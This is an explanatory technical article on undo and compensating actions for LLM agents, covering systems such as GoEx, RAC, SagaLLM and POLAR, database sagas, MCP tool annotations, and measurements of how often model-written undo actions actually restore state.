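# Undo actions for LLM agents and how closely a reverse API call must match the original

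## What an undo action is and why agents need one

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program that connects an LLM to other software. The model chooses an operation, such as deleting a file or booking a seat, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next operation. Engineers call each operation an API call or a tool call. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of operations that a piece of software offers to other programs. A call has a name and usually some arguments, which are the values that specify its details. In `send_message(to="ana", text="Lunch at one?")`, the arguments are the recipient and the text. An undo action is a further call, or a short series of calls, meant to reverse the effect of an earlier one. For example, `cancelFlight` is the natural candidate for undoing `bookFlight`.

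A call can return a result and cause a side effect, and an undo action reverses only the side effect. The result is what the software sends back to the agent, such as a confirmation number or an error message. The side effect is the change the call makes outside the agent, such as a new row in a database or a lower bank balance. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) gives an example in which the result does not match the side effect. An agent renews a subscription for 1,200, and the payment service takes the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives an error even though the charge was completed. If it tries again, the customer pays twice. Anyone correcting this has to start from the charge, but the agent's own record does not show whether the charge went through.

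Agents need undo actions partly because they make mistakes. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GOEX*, proposed pairing an agent's actions with undo actions, and they built GoEx, a runtime (software that executes the calls a model has chosen). In their running example, a user asks a personal assistant with access to their email to send their boss an important message, and it sends a sensitive email to the wrong person instead. In an ordinary mail program, the user would have checked the recipient and the body before clicking "Send", but the assistant sends the email without that step. The user also doesn't see any database queries or web browsing the assistant may have done while composing the email.

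A call can also be correct when the agent makes it and become unwanted later. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that books a flight and a hotel for a trip but then fails to book a car. The user has paid for two parts of a trip that the agent cannot complete, though neither booking was an error. Permissions do not help much with this. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that permission to call a tool does not establish whether a mistake made with it is reversible.

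### Checking before and checking afterwards

People usually supervise an agent by reading its proposed code or call and approving it before it runs. Patil and colleagues call this pre-facto validation. In their alternative, post-facto validation, the call runs first and the person judges the outcome.

The paper argues for checking an action's result afterwards because code is hard to read. Someone who can't tell what a forty-line script will do to a folder can often open the folder afterwards and see whether the right files are in it. This is plausible, and probably true for many everyday tasks, but the paper does not report an experiment in which people checked the same actions both ways.

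The proposal to check an agent's actions afterwards depends on undo, because by the time a person objects, the action has already happened. Rejecting the outcome puts the person roughly where they would have been had they refused beforehand, but only if a working undo action exists. Running the agent in a container, a sealed environment with no access to the rest of the machine, does not remove the need for undo, because users often want the real environment to change. For example, an email sent inside a sealed copy of a mailbox reaches nobody. Isolation also does not show whether the final state is the one the user meant.

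For actions that can't be undone, Patil and colleagues use what they call damage confinement, which limits in advance what the agent can access according to how much risk the user will accept. For example, a user might accept that a pizza occasionally goes to the wrong address but not let the agent access their bank account.

The same paper acknowledges that sending an email "isn't really reversible", so the user whose assistant wrote to the wrong person would have needed a tighter permission, such as reading mail but not sending it, rather than an undo action. Deleting an email through the same service can be undone if the runtime keeps a local copy first.

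Patil and colleagues also concede that their preference for checking outcomes is "somewhat philosophical". They write that it is probably better to taste a cake than to check its recipe, but that for an audit report it might be preferable to check the process. They do not explain the difference, but it seems to depend on whether a mistake shows in the product. Anyone who tastes a cake made with salt instead of sugar will notice the mistake, while an audit report whose writer skipped half the checks can read exactly like a sound one. Much of what agents do falls between these two cases, and one wrong figure in a table of ten thousand rows is closer to the audit report.

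The GoEx paper lists delayed feedback among the difficulties of building on LLMs. A person may learn of an error only after other work has been built on top of it. An undo action that would have worked a minute after the original call may do harm a week later. Checking afterwards is therefore more attractive when errors are visible and someone looks soon.

Checking calls beforehand is still used, and one recent version also relies on undo actions. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human reader with a program. Before a call that would change data, the program searches a hand-written catalogue of tools for a sequence of calls that would reverse it. It refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or only one with a low score. In tests on simulated customer-service tasks with six models in three domains, average task reward rose in eight of the eighteen combinations of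 model and domain. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, but the stronger models often did worse with the gate. As the authors note, reward does not directly measure prevented harm, so the gate may have improved safety in ways the score missed. Like undoing a call after the fact, the gate requires knowing which call reverses which.

### Exact inverses and compensation

"Reverse" has been doing loose work so far. Let *s* be the state of the relevant data just before an action *a*, and let *s′* be the state just after, so that *a*(*s*) = *s′*. An undo action *u* is an exact inverse of *a* from that state if

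*u*(*s′*) = *s*.

Whether an undo action is exact depends on the state it leaves behind, not on the result the call returns. *ACTA*, a formal framework for database transactions (Chrysanthis and Ramamritham, 1992), distinguishes the two, with return(*s*, *p*) for the output of an operation *p* on an object in state *s* and state(*s*, *p*) for the state that the operation leaves behind. An undo action's "success" message is a return value, so it doesn't show that the undo was exact.

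*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) defines a reversible action more strictly. Doing the action and then its inverse must leave every starting state unchanged. Its examples are creating a file and deleting it, and setting a flag and unsetting it. The flag example meets this definition only if the flag was off to begin with. If it was already on, setting it changes nothing, and unsetting it then switches off something that was on before the agent acted. Both starting states lead to the same *s′*, so an undo action that depends on *s′* alone cannot restore the right one in both cases. It also needs information from before the call. The same is true of creating a file, if the software lets a new file overwrite an old one of the same name.

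The inverse of an action can take more than one call. In classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, an action is reversible if some sequence of actions can then restore the initial state. Kang and colleagues start from this definition.

Many actions have no exact inverse, however much information the agent saves. For example, a traveller with 500 in an account might book a flight for 300, leaving 200 in the account and one fewer seat on the plane. If the airline charges 40 to cancel, cancelling frees the seat and brings the account back to 460. So *u*(*s′*) is not *s*, but it is much closer to *s* than *s′* was, and the traveller may well be content. Cancelling is a form of compensation, a further action that reaches an acceptable state but leaves some difference behind. Zhai and colleagues give the cancelled ticket as an example, along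 with sending a correction after an email. The correction is a much weaker remedy because the recipient has still read the original email, and whether a correction is acceptable depends heavily on what that email said.

Improving the agent will not recover the 40. Zhai and colleagues' central claim is that the cost of compensating depends on the available actions, so a better planner or a more capable model cannot remove it once the agent has acted. Their proof follows directly from the definitions, so the result is more a clarification than a discovery, but it is useful because it shows what has to change. Making undo cheaper requires changing the tools, for instance by getting the airline to offer a free cancellation call, or delaying the irreversible step.

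### The saga of 1987

Pairing an action with a counter-action is a much older practice than language models. It comes from databases, where it was a response to the problem of long-running work. An ordinary transaction is a group of database operations that either all take effect or leave no trace. To guarantee this, the database holds the resources involved until the transaction ends, so a long transaction makes many shorter ones wait.

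In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. The database system guarantees that either every transaction in the saga completes or compensating transactions run to "amend a partial execution". Chrysanthis and Ramamritham later explained that the steps can become permanent one by one, before the saga has finished. If step four fails, the system can't discard the changes from steps one to three, because they are already permanent. It has to run something that counteracts them. The half-booked trip has the same structure, with an airline and a hotel chain in place of one database.

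Other transactions may have read and used the results of those early steps in the meantime. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, say that a compensating step should undo the effects according to their meaning, without necessarily restoring the earlier state. In their example, a customer returns goods to a shop, which may give a full refund or store credit, depending on its policy. The sale may also have prompted an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list, and someone has to decide whether to reverse those too. In their model, plain undo is the special case where no other transaction has read what the original one wrote, so compensating for it is the same as restoring the old values. Cancelling an airline reservation can involve more than restoring old values, since the freed seat may go to somebody on the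 waiting list. Their model excludes actions that nobody can invert, such as dispensing money or firing a missile.

They also wrote that a system could sometimes derive the compensating step from the original program and the database's log and current state. In other cases, a programmer had to define the step in advance.

Recovery steps are harder to define in advance for an agent because it chooses each call as it runs, often based on the last result. Perera and colleagues argue that a developer writing recovery code by hand would have to anticipate every path the agent might take. The developer can still specify in advance that `cancelFlight` reverses `bookFlight`, but can't know which flights the agent will book or what else it will have done by then.

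The usefulness of undo actions for agents depends largely on two decisions. The first is who supplies the undo action. The model can write one for each call it makes, or developers can declare pairs of calls and undo actions that the agent must use. The second is whether a stored undo action still fits the next call of the same name, which will probably carry different arguments. Patil and colleagues give the example of a Slack message. They note that recording `delete_slack_message` as the reverse of `send_slack_message` is not enough, because the number of messages to delete could be one of the arguments. Matching on the name alone may therefore delete too many messages, while requiring identical arguments will hardly ever produce a match, because people seldom send the same message to the same person twice.

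## Letting the model write the undo action

When nobody has declared how to reverse a call, the model that chose the call can also write the reverse call. It has usually just read the service's documentation, and a page that describes `create_event` will probably describe `delete_event` too. In principle, this works on a service the agent has never used, and neither the agent's developers nor the service's have to prepare anything.

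Developers cannot declare the reverse of every action in advance, because an agent often acts by writing a short program instead of picking an operation from a list. For example, a script that sorts and renames the files in one particular folder does not exist until the agent writes it.

The model's context also includes details of the particular action that a general rule leaves out. If the model reads that a meeting starts at ten and then moves it to three, it can use the old time to write the undo action. A developer who writes a general rule for undoing such moves has to specify where the old time will come from.

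### GoEx's procedure for web APIs

Patil and colleagues built this method into GoEx and offered pairs declared by developers as the alternative. For a web API, meaning a service such as Slack or an online calendar that the agent reaches over the internet, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The user authorises GoEx to act on the service and says what they want done.
2. The model writes code for the action. For a service like Slack, GoEx gives the model the location of the file that holds the user's access token, not the token itself.
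3. GoEx searches the reversion set, a stored table of actions and their reverse calls, for a call that reverses this one.
4. If the table has no entry, GoEx prompts the model to write a reverse call.
5. GoEx runs the action in a container, with credentials only for the service that the user's request mentions.
6. If the user wants the action reversed, GoEx runs the reverse call and records whether it worked, so that later tasks can use the answer.

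The container in step 5 protects the user's computer from bad code, but the call still changes the real calendar or Slack channel.

A prompt that covers steps 2 and 4 together might read as follows. The wording and the calendar service are invented for illustration.

> The user wants to move the meeting with Ana to three o'clock. The calendar lists event e51, "Ana", on 13 October 2026 at 10:00. The available operations are `create_event(title, start)`, `move_event(event_id, start)` and `delete_event(event_id)`. Write one call that carries out the request and one that would then return the calendar to its present state. Return only the two calls, as a pair.

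The model should return this pair:

```
(move_event(event_id="e51", start="2026-10-13 15:00"),
 move_event(event_id="e51", start="2026-10-13 10:00"))
```

To reverse `move_event`, the model calls `move_event` again with the event's original time. The first call doesn't include that time, so the model took it from the calendar entry in the prompt. Without that entry, it would have had to guess, and might have chosen a plausible but wrong action, such as deleting the event. If the calendar emails Ana about every change, even the correct undo would leave her with two emails about a meeting whose time is the same as before.

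The GoEx paper gives two accounts of when the model writes the reverse call. In one passage, GoEx prompts the model for it whenever the user attempts an action. In another, it does so only once the user wants to revert and the table has no entry. The timing affects which values the model has. If the agent creates an event, the calendar assigns the identifier during the call, so a reverse call written beforehand must leave the identifier blank. If the agent moves an event, a model writing the reverse call afterwards has the identifier, but the calendar no longer shows the old time. The safest course is probably to draft the reverse call and record the old values before the action, then fill in the identifier when the result arrives.

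The agent also needs permission to make the reverse call. Waghmare and Sufi say that a claim of restoration requires, among other things, the authority to restore the earlier state. An agent's token might let it create calendar events but not delete them, in which case the calendar would reject a correct undo.

### Wrong at most once

Patil and colleagues recognise that asking a model for a reverse call "gives no guarantees". Their philosophy is to let the model "be wrong at most once". The model's reverse call may fail the first time an agent uses an operation, but GoEx records the failure, and future calls can take account of it.

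The rule is attractive because it caps the number of failures at the number of entries in the table, no matter how many calls the agent has to reverse. Suppose an agent has to reverse 1,000 calls over a year, and the table groups them under 20 entries. If the rule holds, at most 20 of those reversals fail, however unreliable the model is.

The rule holds only if somebody notices when a reverse call fails. GoEx tests a reverse call only when it runs one, and most users will presumably reverse only a small share of their agents' actions. An entry can therefore stay in the table untested until somebody needs it.

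Even then, the service's reply may not show whether the undo worked, and sometimes no reply arrives. When Sah and colleagues tested agents on lost confirmations like the one in the subscription example, agents that tried again duplicated the change in 53% of trials with two small open-weight models and in 66% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those were forward calls, but an undo call's confirmation can get lost in the same way. GoEx might then record a successful reverse call as a failure. It might also repeat the call, which is harmless for a meeting but could pay a refund twice.

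The user must also be able to tolerate the first failure, which is easy when a meeting is put in the wrong slot and much harder when a customer database is deleted. If each user has a separate table, the same operation can cause a first failure for each of a thousand users.

After that failure, GoEx has a warning but still no working undo. The model can write another reverse call, but that one can fail too. To keep to "at most once", GoEx would have to treat the operation as irreversible after the first failure or get a reverse call from a more reliable source. For applications that need a guarantee, Patil and colleagues let developers fill in the table beforehand.

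Finally, GoEx has to decide which calls can reuse the result. If it matched on the name alone, it would use the example's reverse call for every `move_event` and keep moving Ana's meeting back to ten o'clock. Requiring identical arguments would make nearly every call a first call, and the limit of 20 failures would rise to almost 1,000.

A reverse call that worked before can still be wrong when the original call changes nothing, as with the flag that was already on. Suppose the agent adds Ben to a Slack channel, the user reverses it, and GoEx records that removing a member undoes adding one. If the agent then adds Carla, who was already in the channel, undoing that call removes her even though she had joined on her own.

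### Testing the undo on a copy

For databases and files, GoEx can test a reverse call before anyone depends on it. With a database, GoEx gives the model the original operation and the schema (the list of tables and columns), and the model writes an operation that reverses the original. Patil and colleagues call undoing a change this way the reversal option. The original change takes effect at once, so other users can keep working. GoEx can instead hold the change back until the user approves it, which gives a firmer guarantee but can make other users wait.

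The trial run is called a reversibility test. Copying a large database would be slow and expensive, so the model writes a test-bed along with the action and the undo. The test-bed is a bare-bones database with the same structure as the real one. GoEx sets it up in a container away from the real data, runs the action and then the undo, and checks whether the test-bed is back in its original state. It reports the result to the user, who makes the final decision. Because the test-bed is small, the test takes no longer for a database with ten million rows than for one with ten rows.

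In the notation used earlier for exact inverses, the test shows that *u*(*a*(*t*)) = *t* for the test-bed's state *t*. The user needs *u*(*a*(*s*)) = *s* for the real state *s*. The two can come apart quite easily. Suppose an agent halves every price in a shop's catalogue, and the model proposes doubling them as the undo:

```
UPDATE products SET price = price * 0.5;
UPDATE products SET price = price * 2;
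```

If the test-bed contains one product at 10.00, halving the price gives 5.00, doubling it gives 10.00 again, and the pair passes. The real catalogue has a product at 9.99. Half of that is 4.995, which a database that stores prices to the cent will typically round to 5.00, and doubling gives 10.00. The undo leaves the price a cent too high, as it will every other price with an odd number of cents.

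The example also shows why it is risky for one model to write both the undo and the test. A model that overlooks rounding when it writes the undo will probably overlook it again when it chooses the test prices. Someone else writing the test might have included 9.99 because it is a common shop price.

A test-bed can also lack some of the real database's behaviour. Many databases contain triggers, which are stored rules that run another operation when a row changes. A shop might have one that emails customers when a product on their wish list gets cheaper. If the model builds the test-bed from a list of tables and columns, it may well leave the trigger out. The test would then pass, but the real price cut would send thousands of emails, which the undo action of doubling the prices can't recall.

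GoEx can send the model only the schema and none of the real rows, so that sensitive data doesn't leak to the company hosting the model. This precaution makes some undo actions harder to write. If the agent sets every price to 5.00, the undo needs the old prices, which the model was never sent. The model would have to write an action that saves a copy of the old prices before changing them.

The test is better for files because it runs on a copy of the user's real ones. GoEx gives the container read-only access to the user's folder, copies the folder inside the container, runs the action and then the undo on the copy, and compares the result with the original. The model writes the test code, which can compare every file's contents or only the file names. Patil and colleagues present this choice as a trade-off between guarantees and speed.

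Comparing only file names misses many mistakes. For example, an agent might change "colour" to "color" throughout a folder of documents and use the opposite replacement as its undo. If a document already contained "color", perhaps in a quotation from an American book, the undo would change that to "colour" too, but the file names would still match. Comparing the files' contents would catch the mistake if the copied folder contains such a document. Even that comparison may miss a change to who is allowed to open a file.

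The paper describes no such test for web APIs, and GoEx probably couldn't run one, since it can't copy Slack or an airline's booking system into a container. For now, a generated undo for a web service is first tried on the real account. Patil and colleagues suggest that services could offer dry runs, which predict what a call would do without executing it. A dry run would let the user review the action beforehand, but to test the undo too, the service would have to simulate the action and then simulate the undo from the resulting state.

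### Writing compensations along with the plan

A system can also prepare all the undo actions for a task before the task begins. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the saga, introduced in 1987, to groups of cooperating LLM agents. Its example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget.

A model first proposes itineraries and revises them until the user picks one. SagaLLM then turns the chosen itinerary into five bookings, *T*₁ to *T*₅: the flight out, a hotel in Berlin, a train, a hotel in Cologne and the flight home. Each booking *T*ᵢ gets a compensating action *C*ᵢ, which is an ordinary cancellation with whatever fees apply. If *T*₄ fails because the Cologne hotel is full, SagaLLM runs *C*₃, *C*₂ and *C*₁, and then replans the affected part of the trip.

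In their own description of SagaLLM, Chang and Geng call for a compensating action for each booking but don't plainly say who writes it. Two later papers attribute the job to the model. Kang and colleagues write that SagaLLM produces the compensating actions when it constructs the workflow and that recovery depends on logic generated by an LLM. Perera and colleagues, who repaired the published code after it failed to run for them, write that SagaLLM has a model write the code that carries out the plan, find the operation that compensates for each step, and find the inputs for that operation. They think the model could hallucinate in all three tasks, producing something plausible but false.

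SagaLLM handles the timing problem in GoEx fairly well. Before anything happens, it specifies the operation that will reverse each booking. It gets the details later from a log of each step's inputs and outputs, including confirmation numbers, prices and cancellation deadlines. Chang and Geng keep this log outside the model because models tend to lose track of facts over a long task. The system can therefore cancel a booking many steps later, even if the agent that made it is no longer available.

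It also records which steps depend on which. If the flight to Berlin falls through, the record shows that the hotel booking there must be cancelled too.

SagaLLM uses separate agents for checking, each of which sees only a small part of the task, because Chang and Geng do not trust a model to find its own mistakes. This may catch errors caused by a crowded context, such as a cancellation for the wrong dates. It is less likely to catch a wrong assumption about how the airline's API works if the checking agents run on the same model.

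The user's approval gives less protection than it seems to, because the user approves the itinerary at the end of the first phase and SagaLLM defines the compensations in the second. Someone who has agreed to a hotel in Berlin may not have seen that cancelling it after Friday costs a night's stay. Showing the cancellation terms next to each booking would be an easy improvement.

### How often generated undo actions work

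The GoEx paper reports no success rate for the undo actions its models write. Chang and Geng tested how well agents replan a dinner or a wedding after a disruption, but not how often a generated compensating action reverses a real booking. UndoBench left compensating actions out of its main comparison because its tools had no registered inverses.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, reports that two widely used test environments, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an action was correct but not whether a wrong one could be undone. It also calls rollback the rarest capability in the work it covers.

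Perera and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. RAC, their recovery layer for existing agents, uses a model to find a compensating operation when nobody has declared one. Most of their tests relied on this, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model. On seven planning problems, they also ran a version with handwritten pairs of actions and compensating operations. In the main results, both versions succeeded in all three runs of every problem, but a later comparison in the paper reports that the version with model-found pairs succeeded in only one of three runs on one problem.

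This result is weaker evidence about generated undo actions than it seems. The tools included the compensating operations, so the model only had to recognise `cancelFlight` in a list, which is much easier than writing a reversal from scratch. The score measured success on the whole task rather than the quality of the pairs. The version with model-found pairs recorded compensations on only one of the seven problems, so its pairs were hardly used on the other six.

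The version with hand-written mappings recorded compensations on four. The difference could be chance, since an agent may take a different route each time. The model may also have missed some pairs. RAC assumes that a tool without a compensating operation has no side effects, so it would not have reported a missed pair as an error. Perera and colleagues defend this assumption as a simplification. A command that prints text on the screen has no reverse, and stopping with an error there would disrupt ordinary work. But when a model searches for the reverse call, its failure to find one is weak evidence that the action was harmless.

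The closest thing to a direct measurement is *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026), by the four researchers behind UndoBench. It studies agents that modify their own harness, the software around the model, including its prompts, tools and settings. It does not test third-party services such as Slack or an airline. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, had one attempt at each of 600 tasks. For each task, it wrote a change to the harness, a program to save whatever the undo would need, and the undo itself.

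The change did what the task required in 478 cases. The undo passed in 281 of those and failed in the other 197 (41%). A verification program ran the change and the undo from many starting states, most of them hidden from the model, and compared the final state with the starting one. It also worked out independently which parts of the harness the change had affected, so the model could not pass by leaving an effect off its own list. This is a much better safeguard against shared mistakes than GoEx's test, in which the model supplies the test-bed.

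The 41% probably understates the model's ability to write undo actions. The model had to build each undo from a fixed set of recovery operations, which included none for restoring a file or closing a network connection. Sah and colleagues wrote a program with privileged access to the earlier states, and even it could reverse only 48 of the 197 failed changes with the original set, but it could reverse 191 with a larger one.

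The model also did far better with the larger set. Given brief feedback on each failure and up to four attempts, it repaired 180 of the 197 undo actions. This raised the share of useful changes with an accepted undo from 59% to 96%, the best evidence so far that a model can write undo actions. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, benefited less on a sample of 96 tasks. On the failures that needed the larger set, access to it raised Qwen's repair rate by about 38 percentage points, compared with 99 for gpt-oss-120b.

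The failed repairs are relevant to "wrong at most once". With the original set of operations, starting afresh up to four times fixed only 6 of the 197, and the usual kinds of feedback fixed none. When the feedback named exactly which parts of the state were still wrong, it fixed 38 of the 48 that those operations could handle. GoEx records whether a reversal worked. If these results carry over to other software, it should also record what was still different afterwards.

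A single success is also weak evidence that an undo action works. In a further test on 300 new tasks, Sah and colleagues varied the number of starting states in which an undo had to work before they accepted it. With 2 states, the false-pass rate, measured against 100 hidden states, was 16.8%. With 20 states it was zero, but the share of tasks that ended with a good, accepted undo fell from about 50% to 35%, because the stricter test also rejected undo actions that were nearly always right. GoEx can mark a reverse call as working after a single reversal, from whatever state the user's account was in at the time.

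## Having developers declare the undo pair

The engineers who build a service can test a reverse call in ways that GoEx can't. An airline's engineers know that `cancelFlight` frees the seat, and they can find out whether it also returns the traveller's loyalty points. They can run a booking and its cancellation on the airline's test system, from as many starting states as they like, and compare the database before and after. A colleague can review the pair before anyone depends on it. The engineers do this work once, and every agent that books with the airline can use the result.

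Declared pairs also let a developer restrict an agent to calls that have a declared undo, so nobody discovers after a mistake that a call can't be reversed. The developer can also check in advance that the agent's credentials allow it to cancel bookings as well as make them.

Allowing only calls with a declared undo makes an agent less capable. It could not send email, for example, because nobody can declare a working undo for that. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid looking up a flight, which has no undo because it changes nothing. Developers therefore need a way to mark a call as harmless as well as a way to name its reverse.

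### Registered undo functions in C#

Programmers could declare undo actions for outside software long before LLM agents existed. *Integrating support for undo with exception handling* (Shinnar, Tarditi and colleagues, 2004), a Microsoft Research report, proposed adding a `try_all` block to C#. If an error escapes the block, the system restores the program's memory to its state when the block began. It can't do that for files and other resources outside the program, so programmers register undo functions for those as the program runs. After a failure, the system runs these functions in reverse order of registration.

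In the report's example, a program reads a whole number from a file, which moves its position in the file forward by four bytes. A wrapper around the file library does the reading and registers the undo. In simplified form:

```
value = file.ReadInt()
RegisterForUndo(SeekUndo(file, 4))
```

If the block fails, `SeekUndo` moves the position back by four bytes. Shinnar and colleagues wanted this code in the library because otherwise all its users would have to know how to reverse the library's effects. The same argument favours having the airline declare `cancelFlight` once, instead of having each agent's developer do it.

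The wrapper also stores the undo function's arguments, the file and the number of bytes, at the time of the read, so nobody has to work them out after a failure. But if the read fails after moving the position by two bytes, the program never reaches the second line, so it registers no undo. An agent has a similar problem when a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost.

If an undo function fails, the system ignores the error. Shinnar and colleagues also considered stopping the recovery, which would leave the program in an undefined state, or collecting the errors for the application to read. They chose to ignore errors as the simplest option and expected programmers to write undo functions that don't fail. This is reasonable for moving a position in a local file. But an airline can refuse a cancellation for reasons that the agent's developer doesn't control, so the user needs to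 be told. Perera and colleagues' RAC reports a failed compensation to the user.

### Function sets and pairs in GoEx

GoEx lets developers fill in a table of reverse calls beforehand. It also has a function-calling mode, which is easy to confuse with declaring undo pairs. In this mode, the model selects a function from a set the user has defined and fills in the arguments, instead of writing code for each request.

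A function set doesn't have to contain any pairs. Patil and colleagues write that if the user wants to revert a call made in this mode, the model chooses another function from the set. If the set contains `add_reaction`, `remove_reaction`, `send_message` and `delete_message`, the model can't invent a function, but it can still choose `delete_message` to undo a reaction. A caption elsewhere in the paper describes a stricter arrangement, in which the developer supplies each action with its undo action and the model picks from those pairs.

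Declaring an undo pair doesn't determine the undo call's arguments. For example, one sample request in Patil and colleagues' package description for GoEx is to add a smile emoji to the latest message in a Slack channel. If somebody else posts before the user asks to undo this, the latest message will be a different one. Declaring `remove_reaction` as the reverse of `add_reaction` ensures that the model calls the right function. To remove the emoji from the right message, GoEx also needs an input mapping, which is a rule that fills the undo action's arguments from the original call's arguments, its result or the saved earlier data.

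| What the developer declares | What the model still has to supply |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The reverse call and its arguments |
| A set of functions | The choice of reverse function and its arguments |
| A pair | The reverse function's arguments |
| A pair with an input mapping | Nothing |

GoEx offers the strongest protection when developers combine the table with function-calling mode. Patil and colleagues say that a developer can then restrict the system to calls that developers have "guaranteed" to be reversible. Their quotation marks are apt, because the guarantee is only as reliable as the developer's own testing.

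The released software covers much less than this. In the package description for version 0.0.1, Patil and colleagues label function-calling mode as beta and say it supports only a limited number of Slack features. GoEx can also connect to Gmail, Spotify, GitHub and Dropbox, but the model has to write the calls for those services itself.

### How RAC finds a pair

RAC can get an undo pair from the configuration of the agent framework, the software developers use to build and run the agent. It can also get one from the tool's definition in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for describing services' tools to agents. If neither contains a pair, RAC prompts the model to find one.

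A service that uses MCP runs a server that lists its tools, and agents that connect to the server can call them. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits recently passed 400 million. An undo pair declared in MCP could therefore reach many agents built by developers who have never been in contact with the service's developers.

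Perera and colleagues add one annotation to the tool's MCP definition. Their example is a flight booking, shown here without the descriptions and data types:

```
{
  "name": "book_flight",
  "inputSchema": {
    "required": ["flight_id", "seat_class", "passenger_id"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "x-compensation-tool": "cancel_flight"
  }
}
```

Suppose an agent makes this call, with invented values:

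```
book_flight(flight_id="XY455", seat_class="economy", passenger_id="p17")
```

The airline replies with the confirmation reference `K7QX2M`. RAC stores the call, its arguments and the reply in a log. If the trip later falls through, RAC finds `cancel_flight` in the annotation, but it still needs the right argument. The cancellation requires the confirmation reference, which is not among the three values that the agent sent. It appears only in the airline's reply. The input mapping is therefore:

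```
cancel_flight.confirmation  <-  result of book_flight, field "confirmation"
```

RAC can then call `cancel_flight(confirmation="K7QX2M")`.

The annotation doesn't include this mapping. It holds a single string, the name of another tool on the same server. A developer who declares the pair in the framework's configuration can add the mapping there. Otherwise, RAC gives the model the inputs and outputs of the earlier calls and prompts it to choose the value.

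The model can easily find the right confirmation reference when the log contains one booking. If the agent has booked an outbound and a return flight, the log contains two references, and the model could use the same one twice and leave the other flight booked. Perera and colleagues also note that a complex task could produce a log too long for the model's context, and they suggest retrieving only the relevant parts. A written mapping avoids both problems because it always points to the result of the call that RAC is reversing.

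The annotation also requires both tools to be on the same server, so an airline can't use it to name a refund call that belongs to a separate payment company. It holds only one tool name, so it can't describe an undo that takes two calls, such as cancelling the ticket and then claiming back the airport tax. The airline could get round this by offering one tool that does both.

Perera and colleagues give two different orders for the search. In their design overview, RAC checks the MCP definition first and the framework's configuration second. In their detailed description, it checks the configuration first. The model comes last in both.

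The order in which RAC checks the two declarations matters when they disagree. Suppose the airline's annotation names `cancel_flight`, but a travel company has configured its agent to use `convert_to_credit` because its contract with the airline makes that cheaper. If RAC checks the annotation first, it will ignore the company's choice. Checking the configuration first is probably better, since it also lets the agent's developer correct a bad annotation without waiting for the airline. But an old configuration entry can then override an annotation that the airline has since corrected. RAC could handle both cases by warning the developer about any conflict when the agent starts.

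### MCP's standard annotations

`x-compensation-tool` is Perera and colleagues' own addition to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's standard annotations are a display title and four true-or-false hints, all optional, as listed on the project's blog in March 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Hint | What it tells the client | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | false |
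| `destructiveHint` | Whether a change may be destructive, as opposed to only adding something | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether it is safe to repeat the call with the same arguments | false |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside entities | true |

None of these hints specifies a reverse call. A client (the program that connects the agent to the server) could learn from them that `book_flight` changes something, but not that `cancel_flight` reverses it. An apparent draft of the post, dated three days earlier on a Model Context Protocol preview site, describes a possible `reversibleHint` that the published post doesn't mention. This hint would distinguish, for example, a tool that moves a file to the trash from one that deletes it permanently, but the agent would still have to find the reverse call.

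Developers who want to declare a reverse call today can put it in `_meta`, a field that MCP reserves for custom information. This works well for a company that runs both the server and the agent, but the MCP project warns that off-the-shelf clients won't read a key they don't recognise. RAC's annotation has the same limitation. If an airline added `x-compensation-tool` to every tool it offers, only agents that run RAC or something compatible would benefit.

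A client also may not be able to trust the declaration. MCP requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a hint it couldn't trust. The project compromised by letting each client decide how much weight to give the hints.

That compromise suits an undo declaration less well. A client that wrongly treats a tool as read-only may skip a confirmation prompt, but if RAC follows a wrong compensation annotation, it calls the wrong tool after something else has already failed. Requiring both tools to be on the same server limits the added risk from a malicious annotation, since the agent already relies on that server. It doesn't protect against an honest mistake, such as an engineer entering `cancel_all_flights` instead of `cancel_flight`.

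In its advice on new annotations, the project also recommends that if an annotation is useful only when it is true, it should be enforced elsewhere, for example in the runtime, instead of offered as a hint. A hint that is usually right is good enough for deciding when to show a warning, but not for deciding which booking to cancel. A runtime could meet the higher standard by accepting only undo pairs that its operator has reviewed and tested.

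### Missing and outdated declarations

The MCP project reports that many servers ship without even the four standard hints. Its own example server had hints on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when olaservo (2026) added the rest in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*. Deciding how to reverse a call takes considerably more thought than setting four hints, so developers will probably declare undo pairs for even fewer tools. They can still get much of the benefit by starting with the tools that take payments or delete data.

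A declaration can also become wrong after a developer writes it. Suppose the airline changes `cancel_flight` so that it issues a voucher instead of a refund. Both tools still exist, the input mapping still works and the call still returns a success message, but the traveller no longer gets the money back. The airline's engineers may well notice the problem if the annotation sits beside the code they are changing. A travel company that keeps the pair in its own configuration won't notice unless it reruns its tests. Neither Patil and colleagues nor Perera and colleagues measured how often this happens. A model that writes each undo afresh has an advantage here if it reads the current documentation every time.

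GoEx and RAC can handle a call with no declared undo in opposite ways. If a developer restricts GoEx to the calls in its table, the agent can't make that call. RAC allows the call and treats it as harmless if RAC finds no compensating tool.

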